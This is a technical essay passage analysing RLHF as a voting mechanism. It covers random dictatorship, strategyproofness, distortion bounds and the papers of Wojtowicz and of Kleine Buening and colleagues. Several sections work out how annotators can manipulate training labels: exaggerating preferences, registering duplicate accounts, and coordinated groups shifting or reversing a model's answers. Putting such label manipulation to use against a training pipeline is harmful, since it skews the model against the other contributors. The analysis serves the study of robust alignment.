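Some of the prediction errors occur because people choose inconsistently. In the kidney data, people who saw the same question again chose differently 6.9% of the time, so no model of a person could predict more than 93.1% of those choices. The linear model predicted 89.9%. Accuracy on individual choices therefore understates how well the fitted model captures what a person usually wants.

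Random dictatorship also tolerates overestimates of how strongly someone feels, because it uses only the agent's vote on each query. The fit is most likely to get a vote wrong where the person is nearly indifferent and loses little. But a wrong vote puts that person's whole weight on the query behind the wrong side, and at 60% accuracy there can be many wrong votes.

Estimating preferences can also affect incentives. Agents usually answer comparison questions instead of submitting a preference vector. If the vector fitted to an agent's answers systematically misrepresents their preferences, they might gain by adjusting those answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the mechanism receives the preference vectors directly.

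### Who sets the weights

The weights determine each agent's welfare. If the developer doubles A's odds relative to the others, so that the weights are ½, ¼ and ¼, the chatbot is frank about drugs half the time and about politics three quarters of the time. A's welfare is then 3/8 and C's is −3/8. If C gets the weight of ½ instead, A's welfare is −3/8 and C's is 1/8. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the weights concentrates power in whoever chooses them, and do not settle who that should be.

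Strategyproofness requires only that the weights don't depend on the reports. In the first version of their paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues suggested learning the best odds over time. Learning them from people's reports would break this requirement, because someone could misreport now to gain weight later. The first version also required the planner to announce the odds in advance, but the current version doesn't. Publishing the weights would still let outsiders check that nobody changed them after the reports came in.

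Equal weights are the natural default. *Self-Equivalent Voting Rules* (2025) proves that, when voters can have any strict ranking, the equal-weight random dictatorship is the only rule that satisfies five axioms. Four of them require the rule to ignore voters' names, ignore options' names, never pick an option when everyone prefers another, and never lower an option's chances when it rises in people's rankings. The fifth requires, roughly, that the rule induce a mixture of voting rules equivalent to itself.

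But treating agents equally doesn't determine who counts as an agent. For example, the chatbot data come from a project described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). The project hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform, and Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the 2,387 who had given at least 20 responses. Equal weights give each of them odds of about 0.04%, and no odds to anyone else, including the residents of all other countries.

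A developer who doesn't set weights isn't necessarily treating people equally. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) suggests that a language model trained only to predict text already works like a random dictatorship, in which each writer's chance of being chosen depends on how much text they contributed. The comparison is loose, since what people write is not always what they would want a chatbot to do.

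To apply chosen weights, the developer generally has to know who gave which answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that no method can recover a random dictatorship from pooled pairwise comparisons alone, because different populations can produce identical data. Suppose a model can respond to a question about drugs with a frank answer, an answer with warnings, or a refusal. If half of a population ranks the options in that order and the other half ranks them in reverse, every pairwise comparison splits evenly. The same happens if all six possible rankings are equally common. Yet random dictatorship never picks the answer with warnings in the first population and picks it a third of the time in the second. With only two options per query, the weighted share of votes for each option is enough to reproduce random dictatorship.

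### Registering twice

An agent can gain by registering under two names, without lying about any preference. If C does this and each name gets equal weight, C's odds rise from 1/3 to 1/2, and C's welfare rises from −1/6 to 1/8. With nine extra accounts, C would have ten of the twelve names and odds of 83%. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent this, because it assumes a fixed list of agents.

Rules that remove the incentive respond very little to voters' preferences. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) examines rules that may use chance, treat all options alike, and never reward extra votes or staying away. Such a rule either picks an option at random or draws two options at random and checks whether every voter prefers the same one. If they do, it picks that option. Otherwise it flips a coin between the two, even if only one voter in a million disagrees.

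More is possible when people vote on separate yes-or-no issues and their view of each doesn't depend on the others. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, cite a 2024 result by Fioravanti and Massó on rules for this case that don't use chance. If every combination of outcomes must be possible, the only strategyproof rules that don't reward duplicate votes are those under which each issue passes either if anyone votes for it or only if everyone does. These are the rules "frank if anyone wants it" and "frank only if all want it" from the previous section. Under either rule, a second copy of C's vote changes nothing, but one person can impose an answer on everybody else.

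*Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) points out that these results assume extra votes are free, and studies what happens when they have a cost. A cost should deter duplicate accounts fairly well under random dictatorship with a large pool. Among $N$ agents with equal weights, a second account raises an agent's chance of being picked by a little less than $1/N$, which for 2,387 annotators is about 0.04 percentage points. Few individuals would go to much trouble for that, though a campaign with thousands of automated accounts might. A developer can limit the damage by giving fixed weights to groups whose membership it can verify, such as a hospital's patients and its staff. Duplicate accounts within a group then lower only the chances of that group's other members.

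## When pooled human feedback amounts to a random dictatorship

Most developers never choose how much weight each person gets, because standard RLHF pools all the annotators' comparisons. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a model fitted this way already affects people the same way a lottery over the annotators would. If the annotators answer without noise and each supplies the same share of the labels on every query, that lottery is a random dictatorship.

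### What the fit matches

Let $\mu_z$ be the share of labels on query $z$ that favour the first option. Pooled RLHF picks the parameter $\theta$ that minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\mu_z\log\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)+(1-\mu_z)\log\big(1-\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)\big)\Big].$$

On a single query this loss is smallest when the model picks the first option with probability $\mu_z$. The derivative of $\log\sigma(a)$ is $1-\sigma(a)$, and that of $\log(1-\sigma(a))$ is $-\sigma(a)$, so the gradient of the loss is $-\mathbb{E}_z[(\mu_z-\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta))\,\alpha_z]$. At the fitted parameter $\hat\theta$ the gradient is zero, which means that

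$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\hat\theta)\,\alpha_z\big]=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mu_z\,\alpha_z\big].$$

Subtracting $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_z[\alpha_z]$ from both sides turns the left side into the model's impact:

$$\psi(\hat\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[(\mu_z-\tfrac12)\,\alpha_z\big].$$

This is Proposition 4. The right side is the impact of a procedure that, for each query, picks one of the people who labelled it, with probability proportional to how many of its labels they gave, and answers as that person would. The fitted model therefore gives every agent the same welfare as this procedure. The proof requires queries to have the same distribution in training and in use, because the loss averages over training queries and the impact averages over queries in use.

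Suppose A, B and C from the two-query example each supply a third of the labels on both subjects, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. A prefers frank answers about drugs by 3 and picks them 95.3% of the time. B and C prefer guarded answers by 1 and each pick the frank ones 26.9% of the time. On average, the three pick frank answers 49.7% of the time on drugs and 65.1% on politics. The fitted parameter is about $(-0.01,\ 0.62)$, and the chatbot gives frank answers exactly as often as they appear as the choice in the pooled labels.

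When there are more queries than features, the fit matches only totals across queries. Suppose the chatbot also gets questions about drug policy, with query vector $(1,1)$, and all three subjects are equally common. The labels are then frank 49.7% of the time on drugs, 65.1% on politics and 63.2% on drug policy, while the fitted chatbot is frank 49.1%, 64.5% and 63.8% of the time. The labels and the chatbot still agree on the two sums that determine the impact, which are drugs plus drug policy and politics plus drug policy.

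### Labels without noise

If every labeller always picks the option they prefer, $\mu_z$ is the weighted share of votes for the first option. Pooled RLHF then has the same impact as voting by query, where the aggregator averages the votes and weights each labeller by their share of the labels on that query. This equivalence is Corollary 1, and it implies that noiseless pooled RLHF is strategyproof and unanimous. If each labeller's share stays the same across queries, the shares act as the weights $\lambda$ of a random dictatorship. For A, B and C with equal shares, the chatbot is frank about drugs a third of the time and about politics two thirds of the time, as before.

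Shares can easily differ between queries, for example if a developer sends medical questions to doctors. In an extreme case, A labels all the questions about drugs and C all those about politics, so each decides one subject. This rule is still strategyproof, though it is not a random dictatorship. But if annotators can choose how many comparisons to label, they can choose their own weight. If C labels twice as many as each of the others, C's share rises from a third to a half, just as if C had registered twice.

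Real labels are noisy, and Corollary 4 bounds how much this matters. Let honest labellers pick the first option with probability $\sigma(\eta\,\alpha_z\cdot\theta_n)$, where a higher precision $\eta$ means more consistent answers. With shares that are the same on every query, the distance between the impact of pooled RLHF and that of the random dictatorship is at most

$$\mathbb{E}_z\|\alpha_z\|\;\sum_n\lambda_n e^{-\eta m_n},$$

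where $m_n$ is the smallest preference gap $|\alpha_z\cdot\theta_n|$ that labeller $n$ has on any query. In the example the gaps are 3 for A and 1 for B and C. At $\eta=1$ the bound is 0.26, which is useless, since no coordinate of the impact can exceed 0.25. The real distance is 0.08. At $\eta=5$ the bound is 0.0045 and the real distance 0.0022. A labeller who is close to indifferent on even one query keeps their term in the bound large, although that query may matter little to them.

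The precision of real labels varies a good deal. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa et al., 2025) reports substantial noise in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data set of human preferences, and better alignment after removing the labels its method flagged as wrong. In pooled data, though, a label that goes against the general pattern may come from a careless annotator or from one who disagrees with the rest, and removing the label of an annotator who disagrees takes away that person's vote.

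Developers also often penalise large parameters to keep the fit stable. Adding $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss shifts the impact by exactly $-\rho\hat\theta$, which makes the chatbot less decisive. With noiseless labels and $\rho=0.05$, the frequencies for A, B and C move from 33% and 67% to 38% and 62%. B's welfare falls from 0.33 to 0.24, and C's loss falls from 0.17 to 0.12.

### Why exaggeration pays when labels are noisy

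Suppose now that a labeller can answer as if they had some other preference vector $r_n$, and that choices still follow the noisy model. With fixed shares, the fitted model's impact is $\sum_n\lambda_n\psi(r_n)$, so agent $n$ gets welfare

$$\lambda_n\,\theta_n\cdot\psi(r_n)+\sum_{m\ne n}\lambda_m\,\theta_n\cdot\psi(r_m).$$

Only the first term depends on what agent $n$ does, as in the proof that random dictatorship is strategyproof. Under random dictatorship the truth makes that term as large as possible. Here it doesn't. If the agent reports $\nu\theta_n$, which keeps the direction of their preferences and multiplies the strength by $\nu$, the term grows at the rate

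$$\lambda_n\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[(\alpha_z\cdot\theta_n)^2\,\sigma'(\nu\,\alpha_z\cdot\theta_n)\big]>0.$$

The agent therefore always gains by exaggerating a little more, whatever the other labellers do. As $\nu$ grows, the agent's contribution approaches their ideal impact without reaching it, so there is no best report. Wojtowicz and colleagues state this as Corollary 3.

In practice the exaggeration looks quite innocent. B and C, who pick guarded answers about drugs 73% of the time when they label honestly, would pick them every time, and no other distortion of their labels would serve them better. An annotator who is asked which answer is better and always names the one they prefer has arguably done the job well.

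The effects on welfare in the two-query example are as follows:

| Behaviour of the labellers | Frank about drugs | Frank about politics | A's welfare | B's welfare | C's welfare | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest and noisy | 49.7% | 65.1% | 0.222 | 0.228 | −0.225 | 0.075 |
| Only C exaggerates without limit | 40.7% | 63.5% | 0.063 | 0.249 | −0.156 | 0.052 |
| All exaggerate without limit | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0 | 0.333 | −0.167 | 0.056 |

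The last row is the random dictatorship. A would much prefer everyone to be honest, but if A stays honest while B and C exaggerate, A gets −0.047 instead of 0.

Exaggeration lowers mean welfare here because it removes the information that noise in honest labels carries about how strong each preference is. A's preference for frankness about drugs is strong enough to bring the honest labels almost level, despite the two votes against it. Once everybody exaggerates, only the number of votes counts, and A loses by two to one. But exaggeration helps when people agree. If all three labellers had C's preferences, honest noisy labels would give each of them 0.79, and exaggeration would raise that to 1. Exaggeration also pushes pooled RLHF towards random dictatorship, which nobody can manipulate because it treats each report as if its author had already exaggerated without limit.

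### What one labeller can do to an optimised policy

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single labeller can do far more damage under other algorithms. In the paper's model, $k$ labellers each answer $n$ comparisons that the developer chose beforehand. Rewards are linear in known features, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. A strategic labeller answers as if they had a different reward vector. The algorithm turns all the labels into a policy, a rule for choosing answers, and the developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across labellers.

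Honesty in this model concerns probabilities rather than individual labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues explain that if labellers could change a label after seeing how their own noise had turned out, manipulation would be hard to tell from correcting a mistake. In Corollary 3, manipulation and correction have the same result, because the manipulation that benefits a labeller most is removing all of their own noise.

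Kleine Buening and colleagues first examine an algorithm called Pessimistic Social Welfare, which estimates the labellers' rewards and picks the policy with the highest total, allowing cautiously for estimation errors. Suppose two labellers have reward vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the two options have features $(½,½)$ and $(¾,0)$. Honest labels give the first option a total of 1 and the second ¾, so the first wins and labeller 1 gets ½. If labeller 1 acts as if their vector were $(1,-1)$, the first option's total drops to ½, so the second wins and labeller 1 gets ¾. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which picks the policy that is best for the worst-off labeller, because someone who pretends to hate an option looks like the worst-off under it.

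The harm to others has almost no limit in the worst case. In a version of their example with numbers filled in, ten of eleven labellers value option *a* at about 1 each, and the eleventh gets nothing from it. Option *b* is worth 0.01 to the eleventh and nothing to the rest, but it scores highly on a third feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeller claims to care about that feature with a weight of 10, the reported total for *b* can slightly exceed the total for *a*. The algorithm then switches to *b*, which gives the eleventh labeller a gain of 0.01 and reduces total welfare from about 10 to 0.01.

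Pooled RLHF limits the effect of exaggeration because labellers only choose between answers. A labeller who acts as if a gap of 1 between two answers were a gap of 10 picks their preferred answer nearly 100% of the time instead of 73%. However much they exaggerate, the pooled frequency changes by at most their share of the labels. But an algorithm that estimates each person's vector can recover the gap of 10 and add all of it to the total.

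The other important difference is what the developer does after the fit. Kleine Buening and colleagues study algorithms that return the policy with the best score, while Wojtowicz and colleagues deploy a model that keeps the randomness it learned from the labels. If a developer optimised the chatbot against the pooled reward of A, B and C, with honest noisy labels, the chatbot would always be guarded about drugs, because the frequency of frank answers, 49.7%, is just below half. A could raise that frequency above half by exaggerating by 8%, which would make the chatbot always frank about drugs and raise A's welfare from 0 to 1.5. With the fitted randomness, even unlimited exaggeration by A alone raises frankness about drugs only from 49.7% to 51.3%, and A's welfare from 0.22 to 0.27.

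The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. Both find that labellers can manipulate RLHF when labels are noisy. Corollary 1 concerns the limit in which a labeller's choices show which option they prefer but not how strongly, and it does not cover a policy optimised afterwards.

### The worst case for any strategyproof algorithm

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every strategyproof algorithm for $k$ labellers attains at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited data. With 100 labellers, that is 1%.

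The proof gives every option its own feature. A labeller's reward vector then has a separate weight for each option and can represent any ranking, so the theorems of Gibbard and Satterthwaite apply. A deterministic strategyproof algorithm must therefore either have a dictator or choose between at most two options. Suppose a dictator values their favourite at 1 and their second choice at just under 1, while everybody else values that second choice at 1 and the dictator's favourite at almost nothing. The algorithm picks the dictator's favourite, which has a total value of about 1, although the second choice has a total value of almost $k$. An algorithm limited to two options does badly when everyone considers both nearly worthless.

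The difficult case for algorithms that use chance resembles the 1,000-voter example in Dutta and colleagues' paper, where every voter has a different favourite but the same second choice. If each voter values their favourite at 1 and the shared second choice at just under 1, random dictatorship again gets a total value of about 1.

The proof in the March 2025 version has a gap here. It assumes that a strategyproof rule must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules restricted to two options, but Gibbard's unilateral rules include others. For example, an algorithm could draw one labeller and choose with equal odds between that person's top two options. This rule is strategyproof and picks the shared second choice half the time, which yields about half of the optimum. The bound appears to hold with a different example. Suppose each labeller has 99 favourites of their own, all barely better than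 a shared option that everyone ranks hundredth. A strategyproof rule that treats options alike can then give the shared option at most about a 1% chance through any one person's ballot, and moving that option further down the rankings makes the chance as small as one likes.

The argument depends on a single choice having many options, so we need a separate analysis of how much welfare strategyproof rules can secure when each query has two answers.

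### The median of estimated preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, that avoids this bound by restricting the problem. For each labeller, it computes a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the reward vector that makes the labeller's answers most probable, and surrounds it with a region of plausible vectors. It then collects every coordinate-wise median that can be formed by taking one vector from each region. The algorithm scores each policy by the median under which it does worst and returns the policy with the best score.

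If the algorithm knows the reports exactly, it optimises for their coordinate-wise median. For A, B and C that median is $(-1,3)$, so the chatbot is guarded about drugs and frank about politics, as it would be under majority voting on each query. Mean welfare is 1/6.

The guarantee holds only if the average feature values that policies can produce form a box, meaning the developer can raise or lower each feature without changing the range available for the others. The best policy then raises features with a positive median weight and lowers those with a negative one. As with the median on a line, a labeller who wants more of a feature can't turn its median weight from negative to positive by misreporting, so honest reporting is optimal for each feature separately.

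The two-query example has this structure because its possible impacts fill a square. Adding questions about drug policy turns the square into a hexagon, and labellers can again gain by exaggerating. Suppose three new labellers have vectors $(3,-2)$, $(2,-8)$ and $(9,-4)$. The median is $(3,-4)$, and since $3-4$ is negative, the chatbot is guarded about drug policy. The first labeller mildly prefers frankness there, since $3-2$ is positive. If that labeller instead reports $(9,-2)$, the median becomes $(9,-4)$, which makes the chatbot frank about drug policy and changes nothing on the other two subjects.

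Even with a box, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof when it has to learn from noisy labels. An estimate of a weight close to zero can have the wrong sign, and a labeller may be able to prevent this by exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, labeller $i$ gains no more from any misreport than a constant times

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

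where $d$ is the number of features. Four times as many comparisons per labeller roughly halve this limit. The factor $\kappa_i$ is large when labeller $i$'s comparisons reveal little about the features of some possible policy. Ordinary guarantees for learning from a fixed data set need good coverage only of the best policy, but a lie might lead to any policy, so here the comparisons must cover all of them. The labeller can't influence $\kappa_i$, because it depends on the questions and not on the answers.

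The welfare guarantee has two parts. The first is a loss of order $\sqrt{d\log(k/\delta)/k}$ from using the median instead of the average, and it shrinks as labellers are added. The second comes from estimation error and grows with $k/\sqrt n$. If the number of labellers rises from 10 to 100, each must provide roughly 100 times as many comparisons to keep this second part from growing. The factor $k$ remains even if all labellers have identical preferences, although pooling their answers would then give a better estimate.

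Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the algorithm converges to the optimal policy as the numbers of labellers and samples increase. That seems too strong, because convergence requires the median to approach the average, which it doesn't do in a skewed population. Suppose equal numbers of labellers share the preferences of A, B and C. However many labellers there are, the median weight on frankness about drugs stays at −1 and the average at ⅓. The chatbot remains guarded about drugs, and mean welfare stays at 1/6 when ⅓ is possible. The March 2025 proof relies on a lemma that covers any distribution of preferences with thin tails, which would include this one. Convergence is more plausible when preferences are spread symmetrically, or at least when the median and average weights have the same sign on every feature.

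### How much an individual labeller has at stake

These theorems describe what labellers could gain by answering strategically, but not how many would try. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists strategic labellers alongside inattentive and ideologically motivated ones, and adds that a platform's contracting process selects who labels. That selection sets the weights in a pooled fit before labelling begins.

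In a pool of three, C gains 0.26 by labelling honestly rather than flipping a coin for every answer, and unlimited exaggeration adds another 0.07. If C is one of 2,387 annotators with equal shares, honest labelling gains C about 0.0003 and exaggeration adds less than 0.0001. With so little to gain, an annotator has hardly any reason to lie or to read the answers carefully. A coordinated group has more to gain. If 240 of the 2,387 annotators act together, they supply about 10% of the labels and can change how often the chatbot gives a particular answer to any query by up to 10 percentage points. If the policy is instead optimised against the pooled reward, the group could reverse the answer to every query on which the others are closely divided.

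## Which welfare outcomes are within reach

A developer who settles on a random dictatorship has only the weights left to choose. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the expected impacts these weights can produce are exactly the *convex hull* of the agents' ideal impacts, the smallest convex set that contains all of them. This is because the expected impact is always a weighted average of the ideal impacts, and any weighted average of them comes from some choice of weights.

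In the two-query example, the ideals of A, B and C are three corners of the square, so the hull is a triangle that covers half of it. No weights can bring the chatbot near the missing corner, $(¼,-¼)$, where it would be frank about drugs and guarded about politics. Inside the triangle, mean welfare is

$$\tfrac13\lambda_A+\tfrac16\lambda_B-\tfrac13\lambda_C,$$

which is largest when A has all the weight. Mean welfare is linear in the weights for any population, so the best random dictatorship by this standard is always a plain dictatorship of some agent. But the developer has to fix the weights before seeing any reports, and so can't go looking for the right dictator.

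Wojtowicz and colleagues note that if the agents' preferences point in every direction, the hull comes close to the whole set of possible impacts. Covering every direction takes many agents when there are many subjects. With 15 unrelated yes-or-no subjects, the set has 32,768 corners, and the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data could occupy at most about 7% of them.

### Three subjects

Suppose a chatbot gets questions about drugs, politics and medicine equally often. Each subject has its own feature, so the queries are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and the possible impacts fill the cube $[-1/6, 1/6]^3$. Three agents, who count equally towards welfare, have preference vectors $(1,1,-1)$, $(1,-1,1)$ and $(-1,1,1)$. Each agent wants frank answers on two subjects and guarded answers on the third. On each subject, two of the three agents want frank answers.

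The utilitarian optimum is to be frank about everything, which gives each agent $(1+1-1)/6=1/6$. If the model follows one agent, that agent gets ½ and the other two get −1/6 each. Mean welfare is then 1/18, a third of the optimum, whichever agent is drawn and however the draw is weighted. In the cube, the coordinates of every point in the hull, including each agent's ideal, add up to 1/6, while those of the optimum add up to ½.

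Majority voting on each query makes the chatbot frank about everything, which reaches the optimum. All three agents prefer it to the equal-weight lottery because each gets 1/6 instead of 1/18. An agent with more than half of the weight would prefer the lottery.

Suppose everyone feels equally strongly about a query and a share $p$ of the agents favours the more popular answer. Majority voting always gives that answer, and equal-weight random dictatorship gives it with probability $p$. Measured as the gain over a coin flip, random dictatorship therefore attains a fraction $2p-1$ of the optimum. This is 20% for a 60 to 40 split, a third for a two-to-one majority, and 80% for a 90 to 10 split.

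Majority voting does well here only because the agents feel equally strongly. Three other agents might have preference vectors $(3,-1,-1)$, $(-1,3,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,3)$. Each cares most about frank answers on one subject and mildly prefers guarded answers on the other two. Their vectors average $(⅓,⅓,⅓)$, as the first group's do, so being frank about everything is again optimal and again gives each agent 1/6. But on each subject, two of the three agents now vote for guarded answers.

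| Agents | Optimum | Majority by query | Equal-weight lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1,-1)$ and so on | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/18 |
| $(3,-1,-1)$ and so on | 1/6 | −1/6 | −1/18 |

In the second group, each agent wins two votes they hardly care about and loses the one they care about. Majority voting leaves all three worse off than a coin flip would, and all three would prefer to have every answer reversed. Jean-Pierre Benoît and Lewis Kornhauser have studied this kind of inefficiency in issue-by-issue voting. The lottery is also inefficient, but each agent's loss relative to a coin flip is only a third as large, because the lottery follows the majority less closely.

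### Deals that everyone would like to make

The three agents in the first group could each get 3/18 instead of 1/18 if they all reported $(1,1,1)$, because the chatbot would then be frank about everything no matter whom the draw picked. But any one of them could do better still by going back to an honest report. That agent would get ½ when the draw picks them and 1/6 otherwise, for an average of 5/18.

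| Other agents who keep the deal | Welfare from keeping it | Welfare from reporting honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3/18 | 5/18 |
| One | 1/18 | 3/18 |
| Neither | −1/18 | 1/18 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gains an extra 2/18 by being honest, whatever the others do, as strategyproofness requires, but if everybody is honest, everybody ends up with 1/18. The earlier example of X and Y had the same structure, except that their deal made a third agent worse off, while a deal here would harm nobody.

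A stronger property would rule out such deals. *Heterogeneous Facility Location with Limited Resources* (Deligkas, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris, 2021) calls a mechanism *group-strategyproof* if no coalition can misreport together in a way that makes every member strictly better off. The paper studies a town that can afford only one of two facilities, say a library or a basketball court, and already knows where everyone lives. In this setting, random dictatorship with a careful rule for ties is group-strategyproof in a "universal" sense, and it always attains at least two-thirds of the best possible welfare.

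A mechanism is universally group-strategyproof if it draws at random among deterministic rules, each of which is group-strategyproof. The three agents' deal doesn't violate this property. Once the draw has picked an agent, that agent would have done better by reporting honestly, so not every member of the coalition has gained. Before the draw, however, all three gain in expected welfare. Agents who care about expected welfare will judge the deal at that point, so the universal property gives a developer little protection against organised groups.

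With only one query, members of a group have nothing to trade. Raising the odds of one answer hurts anyone who wants the other, so a coalition can contain only people who want the same answer, and they are already voting for it.

Something similar holds on a line where every point is available. For any outcome, the distances to it from a coalition's leftmost and rightmost members add up to at least the gap between those two members. When members report honestly and the draw picks one of them, the distances add up to exactly that gap, so the two outermost members can't both gain by lying. This protection disappears if only some points are available. Suppose a strictness scale has only the settings 0, 5 and 10, one person wants 2 and another wants 8. If they honestly report their nearest settings, 0 and 10, each ends up 5 steps from their ideal on average, but if both report 5, each is only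 3 steps away. *On Voting and Facility Location* (2015) notes that random dictatorship is group-strategyproof when every location is available, but not when voters choose from a list of candidates.

### Unbounded distortion

The lottery attained a third of the optimum in the first three-subject example, and it can do far worse. The *distortion* of a mechanism is the worst-case ratio of the optimal utilitarian welfare to the welfare the mechanism attains. Every random dictatorship has unbounded distortion if impacts vary in at least two dimensions and the welfare of more than one agent counts (Wojtowicz and colleagues, Proposition 3). Under these conditions, for any odds $\lambda$ and any $\delta>0$, there are preferences for which the optimum is positive but the lottery attains at most a fraction $\delta$ of it.

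To construct such preferences, choose a direction $d_1$ in which the set of feasible impacts has a single best point $v$. Then choose a direction $d_2$ at right angles to $v$, along which the feasible impacts also vary. Take an agent $i$ whose welfare weight $w_i$ is between 0 and 1, and let

$$\theta_i=d_1+\varepsilon d_2,\qquad \theta_n=-\frac{w_i}{1-w_i}\,d_1+\varepsilon d_2\quad\text{for everyone else.}$$

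Agent $i$ disagrees with the others about $d_1$, and everyone cares slightly about $d_2$. In the weighted average of the preference vectors, the parts along $d_1$ cancel, leaving only $\varepsilon d_2$. The optimum is therefore $\varepsilon\,h(d_2)$, where $h(d_2)$ is the largest value of $d_2\cdot\psi$ over the feasible impacts.

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, agent $i$'s ideal impact approaches $v$. Since the feasible set is symmetric about zero, the ideal of everyone else approaches $-v$. The lottery's expected impact therefore approaches $(2\lambda_i-1)v$. Mean welfare is $\varepsilon\,d_2$ times the expected impact, and $d_2\cdot v$ is zero, so the lottery's welfare shrinks faster than $\varepsilon$ and its ratio to the optimum goes to zero. The weights $\lambda$ make no difference to this. (For a zonotope the ideals are corners, and a corner stays optimal when a preference vector turns slightly,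 so the lottery's welfare is exactly zero once $\varepsilon$ is small enough.)

On the square of the two-query example, let $d_1=(1,1)$ and $d_2=(1,-1)$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and two equally weighted agents, the preference vectors are $(1.01,\,0.99)$ and $(-0.99,\,-1.01)$. The optimal policy is frank about drugs and guarded about politics, which gives each agent 0.005. Every random dictatorship gives a mean of zero. The ratio is therefore infinite, but the loss is only 0.005 per person, compared with the 0.5 each agent would get if the model followed their preferences on both queries. The optimum shrinks to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, so this construction shows that the *ratio* can be arbitrarily bad but doesn't show that the welfare loss can be large.

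Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the worst case differently, as one where a small group has a very strong preference that an overwhelming majority weakly opposes. In their proof, though, those two sides cancel out, and the lottery misses a small interest that everybody shares. The situation they describe does much more harm than the one in the proof. Suppose that on a single query one agent prefers the first answer by 100 and nine agents prefer the second by 1. On average the ten prefer the first answer by 9.1, so it is optimal to always give it, for a mean welfare of 4.55, measured from an even split between the answers. The equal-weight lottery gives the first answer 10% of the time, for a mean welfare of −3.64. Compared with the even split, the nine agents gain 0.4 each and the tenth loses 40. Majority voting always gives the second answer, which lowers mean welfare to −4.55.

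The condition that more than one agent's welfare counts is necessary. If only agent $i$'s welfare counts and the lottery picks agent $i$ with probability $\lambda_i > 1/2$, the lottery attains at least a fraction $2\lambda_i-1$ of the optimum, because the other agents can at worst choose the exact opposite of what agent $i$ wants. A probability of 75%, for example, guarantees half of the optimum.

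### Strength of feeling is the problem for every strategyproof rule

It follows from Lemma 2 that no strategyproof rule can take into account how strong the preference of 100 is. Suppose one agent has the preference vector $s\,d$, where $d$ is a direction and $s>0$ is a strength, and each of the other $N-1$ agents has the vector $-t\,d$ with $t>0$. Under a strategyproof mechanism, each agent gets the best item on a menu that doesn't depend on their own report. Multiplying an agent's vector by a positive number doesn't change which items are best, so if one agent reports a stronger or weaker preference in the same direction, the value of $d\cdot\bar\mu$, where $\bar\mu$ is the expected impact, stays the same. If several items tie for best, the mechanism may switch between them, but they all have the same $d\cdot\bar\mu$, which is all that anyone in this population cares about.

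By changing the strengths one agent at a time, we find that $d\cdot\bar\mu$ equals some constant $c$ however strongly each side feels. With equal welfare weights, mean welfare is

$$c\;\frac{s-(N-1)t}{N}.$$

Welfare is negative if $c$ is positive and the others together care more than the single agent, or if $c$ is negative and the single agent cares more. If $c$ is zero, welfare is zero in both cases. Therefore, no strategyproof rule can guarantee a positive fraction of the utilitarian optimum, whether or not it uses chance or is unanimous.

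With the ten agents above, the rule must give the first answer with the same probability whether the lone agent prefers it by 100 or by 1. The agents' combined preference is 91 in favor of that answer in the first case and 8 against it in the second. Only a fair coin flip avoids negative expected welfare in both cases, and its expected welfare is zero in each.

This limit prevents a strategyproof rule from responding to whether A cares more than B does, but such a rule can still respond to which subjects an agent cares about most. An example is one that rescales every report to a fixed length and averages them.

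Payments, which a later section covers, avoid the limit by making it costly to claim strong feelings. The developer could also accept a rule that people can manipulate slightly. Mennle and Seuken prove that, for voting rules, the first small increase in manipulability brings the largest improvement.

### A bound from the spread of preferences

All these bad cases involve people who disagree, so the lottery should do well when preferences are similar. Proposition 6 makes this precise. If $\bar\theta_w$ is the weighted average preference vector, then the welfare a random dictatorship loses compared with the optimum is at most

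$$\operatorname{diam}(\bar\Psi)\;\sum_n\lambda_n\,\|\theta_n-\bar\theta_w\|.$$

Here $\operatorname{diam}(\bar\Psi)$ is the largest distance between two feasible impacts, and the sum is the average distance of the agents' vectors from $\bar\theta_w$.

The proof compares the utilitarian optimum $\psi^\star$ with agent $n$'s ideal impact $\psi_n^\star$. Agent $n$ likes $\psi_n^\star$ at least as much as $\psi^\star$, so $\theta_n\cdot(\psi^\star-\psi_n^\star)\le 0$. Following agent $n$ therefore loses at most $(\bar\theta_w-\theta_n)\cdot(\psi^\star-\psi_n^\star)$ in welfare. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, and no two feasible impacts are further apart than the diameter. So the loss is at most the diameter times the distance between agent $n$'s vector and the average one. Weighting these bounds by each agent's probability of being drawn and adding them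 gives the sum above.

The bound is too loose to be useful for A, B and C. Their vectors lie 3.33, 2.40 and 4.22 from the average $(⅓,1)$, and the diagonal of the square is 0.71, so with equal weights the bound on the lottery's loss is 2.35. The optimal welfare is 0.33, and even a chatbot that did the opposite of the optimum on every question would lose only 0.67. The lottery actually loses 0.28.

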